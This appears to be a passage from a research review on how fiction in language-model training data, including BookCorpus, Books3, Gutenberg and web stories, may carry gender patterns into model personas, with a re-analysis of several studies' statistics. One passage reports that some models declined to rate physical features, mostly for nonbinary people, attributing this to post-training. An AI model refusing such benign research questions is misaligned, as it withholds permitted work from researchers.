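Luo and colleagues conclude that novels from a male perspective systematically objectify women and that novels from a female perspective do not. The evidence for the first claim is reasonable, although the agency effect is small. An average of 0.067 means that if women act in 50% of their mentions, men act in about 53%. The second claim is much less certain. Women's novels have a higher average appearance score than men's, but there are only 23 of them and a few have extreme scores, so the true average could easily be zero.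 Most of them have negative scores. Failing to rule out zero in such a small group doesn't show that women's novels differ from men's.

Stuhler examines agency on a far larger scale, covering fiction from 1850 to 2010. When male and female characters act on each other, men perform 53.6% of the actions and women 46.4%. The gap nearly halved over the period, with a reversal during much of the twentieth century, and has stayed at around five percentage points since about 1990.

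Women's novels show this gap too, though it is smaller than in men's novels, where it is about three times as large in some periods. The larger sample still makes it hard to believe that women wrote without any such bias. Stuhler found that men's greater importance as characters accounts for only 18.7% of the gap.

Male and female characters also do different things. In the mid-nineteenth century, men performed about three physical actions for every two by women. Men's share of villainous acts, such as killing and harming, was almost as high at the end of the twentieth century as in the 1850s. When a man and a woman are talking and one explains something to the other, the man does the explaining 61% of the time, while women are typically the ones who refuse a suitor or smile at someone. A language model that learned these patterns might write equal numbers of men and women but still have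 the men act and the women respond.

Luo and colleagues' collection also suggests that novelists may tend to choose narrators of their own gender. Thirty of the novels have a first-person narrator of one gender and an author of known gender, and the genders match in 26 of them. Men wrote 19 with a male narrator and two with a female one, while women wrote seven with a female narrator and two with a male one. The collection consists of the most popular old books in one library, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

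### Gender in "neutral" descriptions

Researchers in accessibility and AI ethics often recommend that a system describe a stranger's visible features, such as short hair, instead of guessing "he" or "she". This assumes that the features are gender-neutral. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested that assumption in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, using 316 short descriptions such as "a chiseled jawline".

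They asked 304 Americans to judge, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a nonbinary person had the feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one of the three, to discourage direct comparison. For 53% of the features, ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others. Ratings for nonbinary people were the lowest on average and the least consistent.

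This does not mean that half of the physical description in novels is gendered, because only 96 of the 316 features came from novels. Chatbots supplied 170, and the other 50 came from people who had looked at pictures and listed what made a face seem like a woman's, a man's or a nonbinary person's. Among those 50, a high rating for women usually meant a low one for men (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect opposition), which is unsurprising given how they were collected. Among the 96 features from novels, which were taken from six popular books including *Twilight* and the first *Harry Potter*, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.27. Novelists apparently describe many features that readers find plausible for anyone.

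Wan and colleagues asked 16 language models the same question. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.669, and GPT-OSS-20B was furthest from them, at 0.173. The models tended to avoid the ends of the scale, and their ratings matched the human ones less closely for men than for women. Some models also declined to answer, mostly when the question was about nonbinary people. Base models rarely did, which suggests that post-training causes the refusals.

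Post-training generally brought the base models' ratings closer to the human ratings, but did not consistently improve their order. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the typical error for men fell from 1.49 points to 1.15, while the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.57. The ranking of features from least to most masculine therefore seems to form largely in pretraining, much as the ranking of occupations did in OLMo 3. However, it could come from any kind of text, not only fiction. Base models are also poorly suited to answering questionnaires, so part of the improvement after post-training may only reflect more accurate use of the rating scale.

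The researchers then studied LitBank, a collection of 100 works of fiction from before 1923. Asking people to rate every description would have taken too long, so they trained a model to predict the human ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings held out from training. The predicted ratings were more masculine for male characters' features and more feminine for female characters' features, to about the same degree. The predictions reflect the views of present-day Americans, not Victorian authors, so they suggest that readers today still associate old physical descriptions with gender.

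Male and female novelists described female characters in much the same way, but men gave male characters features with a weaker feminine association (4.06 on the seven-point scale, against 4.22 in women's books). If this difference is real, men's books may separate the genders more sharply because of how they describe men, not because they exaggerate a lone female character. But the 0.16-point difference is small, and chance could produce it fairly easily when a study makes several comparisons. It also covers only physical features.

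### Several codes of gender

Male and female novelists of the same period have also described gender differently. Underwood and colleagues trained separate models on men's and women's books from 1800 to 1999 and found that women consistently used "conscience", "busy", "spend" and "endeavoured" for female characters, while men treated these words as masculine. Both men and women often made characters of the opposite sex the object of the verb "marry".

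Models trained on men's books disagreed only partly with models trained on women's books, with a correlation of 0.549 between their predictions. The correlation was 0.666 between two models trained on different samples of men's books and 0.594 between two trained on different samples of women's books, so male authors seem to have had a more uniform idea of gender than female authors did.

The way novels portrayed masculinity also changed a great deal. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* applies a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to passages of about 500 words in which men outnumber women. It identifies six kinds of masculinity from these groups, including the chivalrous aristocrat, the Christian and the breadwinner. The polite gentleman, marked by words such as "proposal", "pardon" and "consent", fell from 22.6% of this material in the earliest novels to 1.5%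 in the latest. Adventurers rose from 4.9% to 24.4%, mostly on land rather than at sea.

The exact percentages depend on a fairly small set of canonical books, and a few authors may have a large influence. Some of the characters counted as men on the frontier are probably Jack London's dogs, because the filter for character names missed Buck and Fang. The directions of change were the same when the model sorted the words into anywhere from seven to twelve groups. The gentleman was more than twice as prominent in women's novels as in men's, while the adventurer was almost twice as prominent in men's.

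In *Professor uses big data to research history of gender in fiction* (2018), Underwood says that models using evidence from different periods "can learn to define masculinity or femininity differently". Each of those models was small and was trained on a single period. Training a language model on several centuries of fiction exposes it to all of these definitions at once, and some are incompatible. A reference to a house suggests a male character in 1820 but weakly suggests a female one in 1990. The word "conscience" suggests a character of the same gender as the author.

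A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so it could learn to follow one set of gender conventions after a curate's proposal and another after a detective's grin. This would let it reproduce several masculine and feminine styles from fiction, whereas simply averaging its training text would cancel out many of these signals. The influence of these styles on a chat assistant would then depend on which books were common in the training data and which of their characters the assistant most resembled.

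## Which fiction is in the training data

Developers of language models have mostly used whatever fiction they could download, including self-published romances, pirated bestsellers, out-of-copyright classics and stories on ordinary web pages. This selection is very different from the university library collections used for long-run counts of authors and characters by gender. The main descriptions of the training collections don't report the gender split of authors, so any estimate has to rely on genre, period and a few small samples.

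### Collections of books

The best-documented collection is BookCorpus. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT built it in the mid-2010s from free books of at least 20,000 words on Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, and Google combined it with Wikipedia to train its 2018 language model, BERT.

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, found only 7,185 different books in BookCorpus, which was supposed to contain 11,038. Many of the duplicates seem to come from books that Smashwords listed under more than one genre. Romance was the largest genre, at 26.1%, followed by fantasy at 13.6%. There were 600 books about vampires, while the "literature" category made up just 3%. Smashwords opened in 2008, so the books are contemporary, or at least their authors uploaded them recently.

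About 3,200 people wrote the books in BookCorpus, judging by the ratio of authors to free books on Smashwords in 2021. (Bandy and Vincent give 3,490, but their calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185, apparently by mistake.) Among the free Smashwords books, the most productive tenth of authors wrote 59% of the words, so a few hundred people could largely determine the share of BookCorpus written by women. Romance is usually associated with women writers, so women plausibly wrote a large part of the collection, but this is a guess from genre, and nobody seems to have checked the authors' names.

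A later replacement, BookCorpusOpen, has 17,868 books according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). Its books also come from Smashwords, but a smaller proportion of them are romance. It is part of the Pile, a large open collection that many researchers have used to train models.

Books3 is much bigger. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books used to train Meta's Llama models and the open Pythia models, among others. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an investigation by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Llama were fiction, which would be around 57,000 works. Roland and So call this a "massive preponderance" of fiction, although most of the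 books were nonfiction.

Books3 covers bestsellers well, especially recent ones. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, assembled 593 bestselling novels to train models on one decade at a time. Books3 contained about 77% of the whole list, including 59% of the novels from the 1950s, 78% from the 1980s and 92% from the 1990s and 2000s. The true coverage of bestsellers is probably lower, because the researchers left out books they couldn't find online, and Books3, a collection of pirated books, probably lacks those too.

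More men than women wrote these bestsellers, though the gap narrows in recent decades. Books3 has better coverage of recent novels, so it should have a higher share of women authors than a library collection from the 1950s and 1960s. The overlap is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of novels in Books3 that were not bestsellers.

Project Gutenberg offers about 70,000 free books. Most are out of copyright, which in the United States generally means they were published before about 1930. If its fiction followed the library counts, women would have written between a quarter and a half of it. Women's share of the popular titles seems to be towards the lower end of that range, since they wrote 23 of the 79 much-downloaded Gutenberg novels that Luo and colleagues studied.

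Madhusudan and colleagues also compared their bestsellers with Project Gutenberg and reported a small overlap, including about six of the 79 novels from the 2010s. Copyright should keep nearly all novels that recent out of Project Gutenberg, so some of the matches might be older books with the same titles.

### Stories on the open web

Books are now a small part of the text available to developers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, academic papers, computer code and other sources. Most of the data in modern collections comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that doesn't label any page as fiction.

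In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to label web pages by topic and format, and applied it to 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. The "creative writing" format, which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9% of the text, or about 3.8 billion tokens. That is roughly three times the size of BookCorpus. If the same proportion held throughout the Olmo 3 mix, it would contain about 110 billion tokens of creative writing. This extrapolation is probably too high, because the mix also includes code and academic papers.

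The 1.9% is an estimate. The small model agreed with a much larger one on about 92% of the pages that the larger model found easy to classify, but on only about 80% in the worst category. Personal blogs are 23% of the text, so if the small model mistook one blog in a hundred for creative writing, that would account for about 0.2 of the 1.9 percentage points. The topic labels are no better as a guide to fiction. "Literature" makes up 4.9% of the text, but the labelling instructions put a book excerpt about a first date under "social life".

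None of the categories separates out fan fiction (stories that fans write about characters from existing books, films or games), so the labels don't show how much of it is in the training data or who wrote it. People generally think women write most of it, but its characters could still be mostly men if the films and games it borrows from have mostly male casts. A large amount of fan fiction could therefore raise women's share of authors without raising their share of character space by the same amount.

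Different sources of fiction should affect a model's personas differently. Project Gutenberg supplies Victorian and early twentieth-century ideas of men and women, Smashwords contemporary romance, and Books3 much commercial fiction from the late twentieth century. Estimating their average effect would require knowing how much of each a developer used, and the amounts can vary enormously.

Filters are one reason for the variation. Developers usually score web pages for "quality" and keep the best ones, and Wettig and colleagues compared two popular filters. FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational value, reduced creative writing from 1.9% to 1.3% of the text. DCLM-fasttext, which selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, increased it to 5.4%. The researchers also calculated a mixture of formats that should help models do well on two standard tests,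 one of general knowledge and one of common sense, and it contained only 0.3% creative writing.

Two developers could therefore start from the same web pages and one could end up with eighteen times as much fiction as the other, even if neither made any decision about fiction. Some filters have favoured book-like text more directly. *AboutMe* (2024) reconstructs a filter of the kind used for GPT-3, which scored web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, popular web pages and books. These comparisons don't show whether a filter keeps love stories as often as war stories, which would matter for the gender makeup of the fiction that remains.

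### Recognising books that a model has seen

The developers of GPT and BERT named the book collection they used. Many later developers have been less open. The developers of DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 haven't disclosed whether they trained on Books3, and there is no public list of the novels used to train ChatGPT or Claude. However, researchers can identify some of the books used to train a model that anyone can download by testing what it has memorised.

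Cooper and colleagues did this for 14 models and 200 books, half of them chosen at random from Books3. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, *p* would be about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the test every ten characters until the end of the book.

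To check whether a model could pass by luck, they tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training. In the example they describe in detail, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could reproduce only famous quotations, such as passages from the King James Bible. But DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 reproduced distinctive passages from some of the books, so their developers very likely trained them on at least parts of those books.

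The method can't produce a full list of the novels a model has seen, because most models had memorised very little of most books, including books that were certainly in their training data. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. It could also produce a nearly perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* book from its opening words.

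### Why some books count for more than others

A book's presence in the training data can reveal little about its influence on a model. Llama 3.1 70B, the older Llama 1 65B, and Pythia 12B all trained on Books3, which includes *Harry Potter*. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the book, compared with 25% for Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B. Books3 also includes *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, but even Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce less than 0.4% of it.

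Repetition is one likely cause. Famous books appear in many copies and are quoted all over the internet, so a model may be trained on the same sentence hundreds of times. On a smaller scale, 829 books in BookCorpus appear at least three times. A romance that Smashwords also listed under fantasy and young adult had three times the weight of a romance listed only once. Developers also deliberately repeat some sources or sample them more heavily. A source's weight in training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of times the model is trained on it, and a list of titles includes neither number.

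If famous books carry extra weight, women's share of famous books matters more than their share of all books. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, cite two earlier studies that link a book's popularity to how well models recall it. For their own tests, they chose 40 popular books in English from lists of all-time bestsellers and Project Gutenberg downloads. Women wrote 11 of them (27.5%). The sample is small, but the figure is close to the 29% for Luo and colleagues' Gutenberg novels, perhaps partly because both samples drew on Gutenberg's most popular titles.

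The extra weight of famous books may therefore tilt the fiction a model learns from further towards male authors than their share of its training collections suggests. The characters wouldn't necessarily be more male as well. The best-memorised novel in the Llama tests, for example, is by a woman, J. K. Rowling, and its hero is a boy.

Memorising sentences is also different from learning how people in stories behave. A model might recite *1984* without ever talking like Winston Smith, and it might learn from thousands of obscure romances that heroes clench their jaws, even if it can't recite any of them. Memorisation tests detect memorised text much more easily than learned patterns of behaviour, which are more relevant to personas.

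### What fiction added to BERT

Roland and So studied this second kind of learning by training two versions of BERT on two billion words each. They trained one only on Wikipedia. For the other, they replaced a quarter of the Wikipedia text with novels from a new copy of BookCorpus. Any difference between the models should come from the novels or from chance variation between training runs.

The researchers hid words in Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen and asked each model to fill them in. The Wikipedia model was right 65% of the time and the mixed model 63%, an unsurprising gap given that the test used Wikipedia text. But the mixed model was consistently better at about two dozen words, including "she", "her", "herself", "he", "him", "you", "know", "want" and "eyes". It was worse at names such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie". Fiction seems to have helped the model keep track of a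 person from one sentence to the next, even in encyclopedia articles.

On unseen novels, the mixed model got 66% of the words right, compared with 54% for the Wikipedia model. On average, it gave the correct word about twice the probability that the Wikipedia model did. Roland and So also generated fifty sentences from each model. The Wikipedia model's sentences were about elections, ice hockey and pop charts. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue between characters, and another quarter described what characters thought or did.

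To examine gender, the researchers ranked passages from the unseen novels by how much better the mixed model predicted them than the Wikipedia model did. They read the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all had at least one man and one woman. Men slightly outnumbered women overall. The scene they discuss most comes from a romance by Christina Tetreault, in which a woman in a hospital bed watches a man clench his jaw and understands that he wants to argue.

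Roland and So conclude that what BERT learned about gender from fiction is mainly how men and women behave towards each other in a crisis, including how they exert power. They base this on their interpretation of fifty passages, and did not test whether the mixed model had different assumptions about men and women. Human novelists wrote the passages, so the slight majority of men in them is better evidence about BookCorpus than about BERT. BERT is also a small model that fills in blanks and has no assistant persona. The study is good evidence that fiction teaches a model to write characters, but it offers only weak evidence about which gender the model makes them.

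### Fiction compared with other text

Male-skewed fiction would push a model's assumptions towards men only if it were more male-skewed than the text it replaced. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) counted the sentences containing "he", "she" or their other forms in four training collections. The last column is the number of "she" sentences divided by the total for "he" and "she".

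| Collection | Sentences with "he" | Sentences with "she" | Share with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 18.7 million | 13.5 million | 42% |
| Wikipedia | 16.3 million | 4.8 million | 23% |
| 1 Billion Word Benchmark (news) | 5.4 million | 1.6 million | 23% |
| WebText (sample of web pages) | 0.30 million | 0.10 million | 24% |

BookCorpus mentions men more often than women, but by a smaller margin than the other collections, which mention men about three times as often. Its romance novels probably narrow the gap, and a collection of older novels or thrillers might mention fewer women. But even in the 1950s and 1960s, when women's share of character space in fiction was lowest, it was about 30%. Character space and pronoun counts are different measures, but fiction from those decades may still have been less male-dominated than Wikipedia.

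Fiction also uses "he" and "she" far more often than Wikipedia does. BERT trained on about 800 million words of BookCorpus and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, so novels were about a quarter of its text. By Tan and Celis's counts, the novels supplied about 60% of the sentences with "he" or "she", and 74% of those with "she". Adding the novels to Wikipedia raised the share of these sentences that contain "she" from 23% to 34%. If BERT learned to predict men more often than women, the novels more likely weakened that tendency than caused it.

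The same density could give fiction some influence in modern collections, where it is a much smaller part of the text. Per million words, BookCorpus has nearly five times as many sentences with "he" or "she" as Wikipedia. If creative writing on the web resembled BookCorpus and everything else resembled Wikipedia, creative writing would supply about 8.5% of these sentences when it made up 1.9% of the text, and about 21% after DCLM-fasttext raised its share to 5.4%. These estimates are rough because most web pages are not much like Wikipedia, but a text's share of all tokens may understate its importance for gender.

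Tan and Celis also counted how often the pronouns appeared in the same sentence as an occupation that is mostly male or mostly female in the United States. This happened in less than 1% of the pronoun sentences in BookCorpus, compared with 5% to 7% in Wikipedia. Novels supplied most of BERT's pronoun sentences, but only about one in seven of those that also mentioned one of these occupations.

The imbalance was smaller in the novels too. Typically male jobs appeared with "he" about 2.2 times as often as with "she" in BookCorpus, and 5.8 times as often in Wikipedia. These ratios only approximate the workers' genders, because the pronoun may refer to someone else, as in "the engineer thanked her". Still, tests of a chat model's default assumptions most often use an unnamed doctor or engineer, and nonfiction probably influences the results much more than novels do.

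The skew toward men varies across nonfiction. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) found more male words than female ones in an older collection that includes news and technical writing, but a more even balance in articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. In the company filings that make up *BeanCounter* (2024), about 1.6 times as many documents contain "he" as contain "she". This ratio doesn't reflect how often each pronoun appears within a document, so it isn't comparable with the sentence counts.

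The measured size of a skew can depend on what is counted, even within one source. In a sample of 1,000 Wikipedia articles, *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) counted about 1.5 times as many distinct masculine entities as feminine ones, based on nouns such as "actor" and "actress". Tan and Celis found a ratio more than twice as large for pronouns in Wikipedia.

Some female terms appear more often than their male counterparts. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) found the word "female" in 3.5% of Common Crawl documents and "male" in 2.7%. They suggest that writers specify "female" more often because people are assumed to be male by default. If so, a high count of "female" doesn't show that the text is balanced by gender.

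In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) measured how much more strongly each word in the Pile is associated with "she" than with "he", allowing for how common each pronoun is. They used these scores to write sentences with no strongly gendered words, such as "We appreciate that she's here", and tested whether 28 models favored "he" or "she" in them. The models were close to neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences, depending on the model and the test, so the gendered associations of single words can't account for all of the models' preferences.

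Belem and colleagues calculated the scores for the Pile as a whole. Calculating them separately for its novels and its nonfiction would show which associations are stronger in fiction. Training two models the way Roland and So trained theirs could then show whether adding novels strengthens those associations.

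## Models trained on the novels of one period

To test whether the assumptions in novels reach a model, Madhusudan and colleagues divided their 593 bestsellers by decade, trained a separate copy of the model on each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, and asked every copy the same questions. Llama 3 70B made a company's chief executive a woman in 8% of its answers after training on 1950s novels and in 22% after training on 2010s novels. Chance could explain part of that rise, and the decades differ in much more than the number of women who wrote bestsellers.

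### Seven decades of bestsellers

Madhusudan and colleagues took 64 to 97 novels per decade, mainly from the annual bestseller lists in *Publishers Weekly*. They cut the novels into segments of about 8,000 tokens and turned each segment into a completion exercise. In their example, the model is given the first half of a sentence from *Lord of the Flies* and has to supply the second half. They fine-tuned (further trained) three models from 2023 and 2024 on these exercises: Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. They made a separate version of each model for each of seven decades, 21 in total.

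The article's figure of more than 7,772 segments per decade makes more sense as the total for all seven decades, which would mean about 1,100 segments per decade and about 105,000 tokens per novel. If the figure were per decade, the average 1950s novel would be nearly a million tokens long.

The researchers checked that the training had worked by counting how many of the people, places and organisations in a model's writing also appeared in the 1950s novels. For Llama, the overlap rose from 0.4% before training to 23% afterwards, and the other two models improved almost as much. They did this only for the 1950s, and common names such as "John" and "New York" count as matches. The check therefore shows that the models learned to write more like novels, but not that the 1950s versions resembled 1950s novels more than 1990s ones.

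The gender test used five unfinished sentences, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". The other four were about a nurse, a murderer, the top student in a physics class, and whoever cleans the narrator's house. Each version completed each sentence 50 times. GPT-4 then sorted the answers by gender, with instructions to rely on pronouns and ignore names. The researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and found 46 correct. GPT-4 labelled one answer about a cat as nonbinary. Many answers had no clear gender, including one in which robots cleaned the house.

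The table shows the average percentages of women and men over all seven decades.

| Role | Llama: women / men | Gemini: women / men | Mixtral: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 69 / 4 | 73 / 7 | 72 / 1 |
| House cleaner | 35 / 7 | 25 / 8 | 27 / 8 |
| Top physics student | 34 / 43 | 47 / 42 | 29 / 49 |
| CEO | 10 / 50 | 26 / 47 | 22 / 53 |
| Murderer | 4 / 75 | 5 / 58 | 3 / 85 |

(The article's own summary gives 15 / 24 for Mixtral's physics students, about half of what its decade figures average to.)

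The results for CEOs in each decade are less tidy than a rise from 8% to 22% suggests.

| Novels from the | Llama: women / men | Gemini: women / men | Mixtral: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8 / 60 | 20 / 60 | 14 / 70 |
| 1960s | 4 / 50 | 28 / 44 | 20 / 50 |
| 1970s | 8 / 62 | 24 / 48 | 12 / 66 |
| 1980s | 4 / 62 | 28 / 44 | 32 / 46 |
| 1990s | 12 / 36 | 30 / 46 | 28 / 50 |
| 2000s | 12 / 36 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 44 |
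| 2010s | 22 / 42 | 22 / 42 | 30 / 46 |

The trend for female CEOs does not look consistent across the three models, although Madhusudan and colleagues describe their trends that way. Gemini ends almost where it started, while Mixtral rises most in the 1980s and then falls by half in the 2000s.

### How much chance could explain

Each percentage comes from only 50 answers, so 8% is 4 answers and 22% is 11. Suppose that the choice of novels made no difference, and that the 15 answers with a female CEO fell at random into two groups of 50. The probability that exactly *k* of them would land in the first group is

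P(*k*) = C(15, *k*) × C(85, 50 − *k*) / C(100, 50)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding up the results for *k* from 0 to 4 gives 4.5%, and an equally uneven split the other way round is just as likely. Chance would therefore produce a difference this large about 9% of the time.

Madhusudan and colleagues also point to an increase from 4% in the 1980s to 12% in the 1990s, which they suggest may reflect third-wave feminism. The increase is from 2 answers to 6, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

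Llama's rise is more convincing when all seven decades are used. In the Cochran–Armitage test, a standard test for a steady trend, chance would produce a trend as strong as Llama's about 0.6% of the time, compared with 7% for Mixtral's and 54% for Gemini's. But the CEO role in Llama is one of 15 combinations of role and model. If the 15 were independent and none had a real trend, there would still be about a 9% chance of finding at least one trend this strong.

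The fall in male CEOs is better established than the rise in female ones. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, the share of male CEOs fell by 18 percentage points in Llama and Gemini and by 24 in Mixtral. Across the three models, the number of male CEOs fell from 95 in 150 answers to 65, a drop that chance would produce less than 0.1% of the time. Among answers that made the CEO clearly a man or a woman, women's share doubled from 18% to 36%. So the newer novels probably made the models less likely to assume that a CEO is a man. The researchers' significance tests don't measure this change, because they compare men with women within one sentence rather than one decade with another.

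These calculations account only for chance variation in the 50 answers from each finished version. A second training run on the same novels, or a run on other bestsellers from the same decade, might give a different rate, and one version per decade can't show how different. Llama's results for nurses are a reason for caution, because the share of women fell to 42% (21 answers) for the 2000s and returned to 76% (38 answers) for the 2010s. That difference is too large to be chance in the answers alone, but hardly any of the missing women were replaced by men. Half of the 2000s answers had no clear gender.

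Ungendered answers also explain most of what looks like the strongest trend in the data, a fall in the share of answers in which women cleaned the house. Averaged over the three models, that share was 39% for the 1950s and 21% for the 2010s. The share in which men cleaned fell too, from 9% to 6%. Of the cleaners with a clear gender, 81% were women at the start and 78% at the end. The later versions more often wrote about cleaning firms, teams or people they didn't describe.

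### The books or the original model

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the books, not from the models' architecture or original training. Their main argument is that three quite different models gave similar answers after training on the same novels. In all three models' answers, most nurses were women and about half of CEOs were men.

The three models would also give similar answers if they had already shared these assumptions. They learned from overlapping collections of web text and books, in which nurses are usually women. Asking the original models the same question would show whether they had. The researchers did ask them, but they plot the results as averages over all five roles, so the results for nurses can't be separated from those for murderers. Their discussion of what changed covers race and religion but not gender.

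The three models also differ more than they should if the argument is right. Averaged over the decades, 10% of Llama's CEOs were women, compared with 26% of Gemini's. The two models trained on identical novels, yet this 16-point gap is slightly larger than the 14-point gap between Llama's 1950s and 2010s versions. Gemini ran at a higher temperature, which makes less likely answers more common and may explain some of the gap. But Mixtral ran at the same temperature as Llama, and 22% of its CEOs were women.

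The CEO question is odd for the 1950s because the term doesn't appear in that decade's novels. Madhusudan and colleagues count the model's ability to answer anyway as an advantage of their method. But Llama must have learned what a CEO is from its original training, and can only have combined this with what it learned about bosses and businessmen from the novels.

Modern assumptions show more plainly in another question, in which a female colleague introduces her partner at an office party. The 1950s version of Llama made the partner a woman in 74% of answers, and the 1950s versions of Gemini and Mixtral did so in 50%. They are unlikely to have learned this from 1950s bestsellers. The original models had probably learned that someone who says "partner" instead of "husband" may be in a same-sex relationship, and a few dozen old novels didn't remove the association.

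The decade seemed to matter much more when the question was whom a male friend had just got engaged to. In Llama, the answer was a man in 2% of cases for the 1950s and 22% for the 2010s. The share rose from 2% to 34% in Mixtral, but only from 6% to 10% in Gemini. The changes in Llama and Mixtral are unlikely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning on novels can apparently shift some default assumptions a lot while hardly affecting others.

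In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found similar traces of the present in fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. Its output passed as period writing when tested with a program that estimates when a text was written. They then showed expert readers four answers to the same question, one from a book of the period and three from models, and asked which came from the book. The readers chose the book 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model 30%, the ordinary GPT-4o 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini 4%.

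Meta, Google and Mistral had post-trained the three models before Madhusudan and colleagues trained them on the novels. The study shows that novels can alter the defaults of a finished chat model, but it can't show whether an effect of novels in pretraining would survive post-training. As in the *Story Imprinting* experiments, the fiction also came last and in concentrated form, which probably gave it more influence.

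### Decades and authors

Even without the doubts about chance and the original models, the study would be weak evidence about the effect of novelists' gender. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, women's share of bestsellers grew, but so did the number of women who ran companies, the number of novels set in offices, and the use of the term "CEO". A man writing in 2015 would probably describe a different executive than a man writing in 1955. Madhusudan and colleagues recorded every author's gender, but used it only to count the men and women in each decade. They didn't train separate versions of a model on the women's and men's novels from the same decade.

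To find out how a group of writers influenced opinions about marriage, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens suggest fine-tuning models with and without that group's works. Researchers could do the same for gender with the 97 bestsellers from the 1990s. The two sets would need equal amounts of text and a similar mix of genres, because a set with most of the romances would differ from one with most of the thrillers regardless of who wrote them. Several training runs on each set would show how much the results vary by chance.

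Such an experiment would also need many more than 50 answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 22% at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 100 answers from each version. For a difference between 8% and 12%, they would need about 880. The size of the difference is hard to predict. Women's novels give female characters much more space than men's novels do, but that doesn't show how often a model trained on either would make a CEO a woman. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the characters or the authors' style had caused it. Some pretraining experiments separate the two more cleanly by changing only the pronouns in a text.

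### Models trained only on old text

In principle, training a model from scratch on old text avoids carrying over modern assumptions from an existing model. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens trained a small model, GPT-1914, on books published between 1880 and 1914. It has 774 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and they put the cost of training at $1,440. Its prose matches the period well but is often incoherent.

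In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, a much larger model, as a "vintage" language model. It has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, a cutoff they chose for copyright reasons. The text had to come from scans of printed pages. In their tests, models trained on scans with uncorrected errors learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

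TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, going through the collection about two and a half times.

Some information about later events reached both models. talkie-1930 can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and has some information about the United Nations. TypewriterLM gave a date in 1918 for the founding of Czechoslovakia. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues identified a likely source, a series of reports on mineral resources that their filter had let through because the series began in 1882. They note that social values from after 1913 could also have leaked in, and would be much harder to detect than an anachronistic date.

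Training these models to hold conversations introduces a different kind of modern influence. Levine and colleagues wanted to avoid present-day expectations of how an assistant should behave, so they first fine-tuned talkie-1930 on questions and answers made from old reference works, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. But they then trained it to produce replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and afterwards on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern chatbot. If talkie-1930's assistant seems masculine or feminine, the cause could be the novels, the etiquette manuals or Claude.

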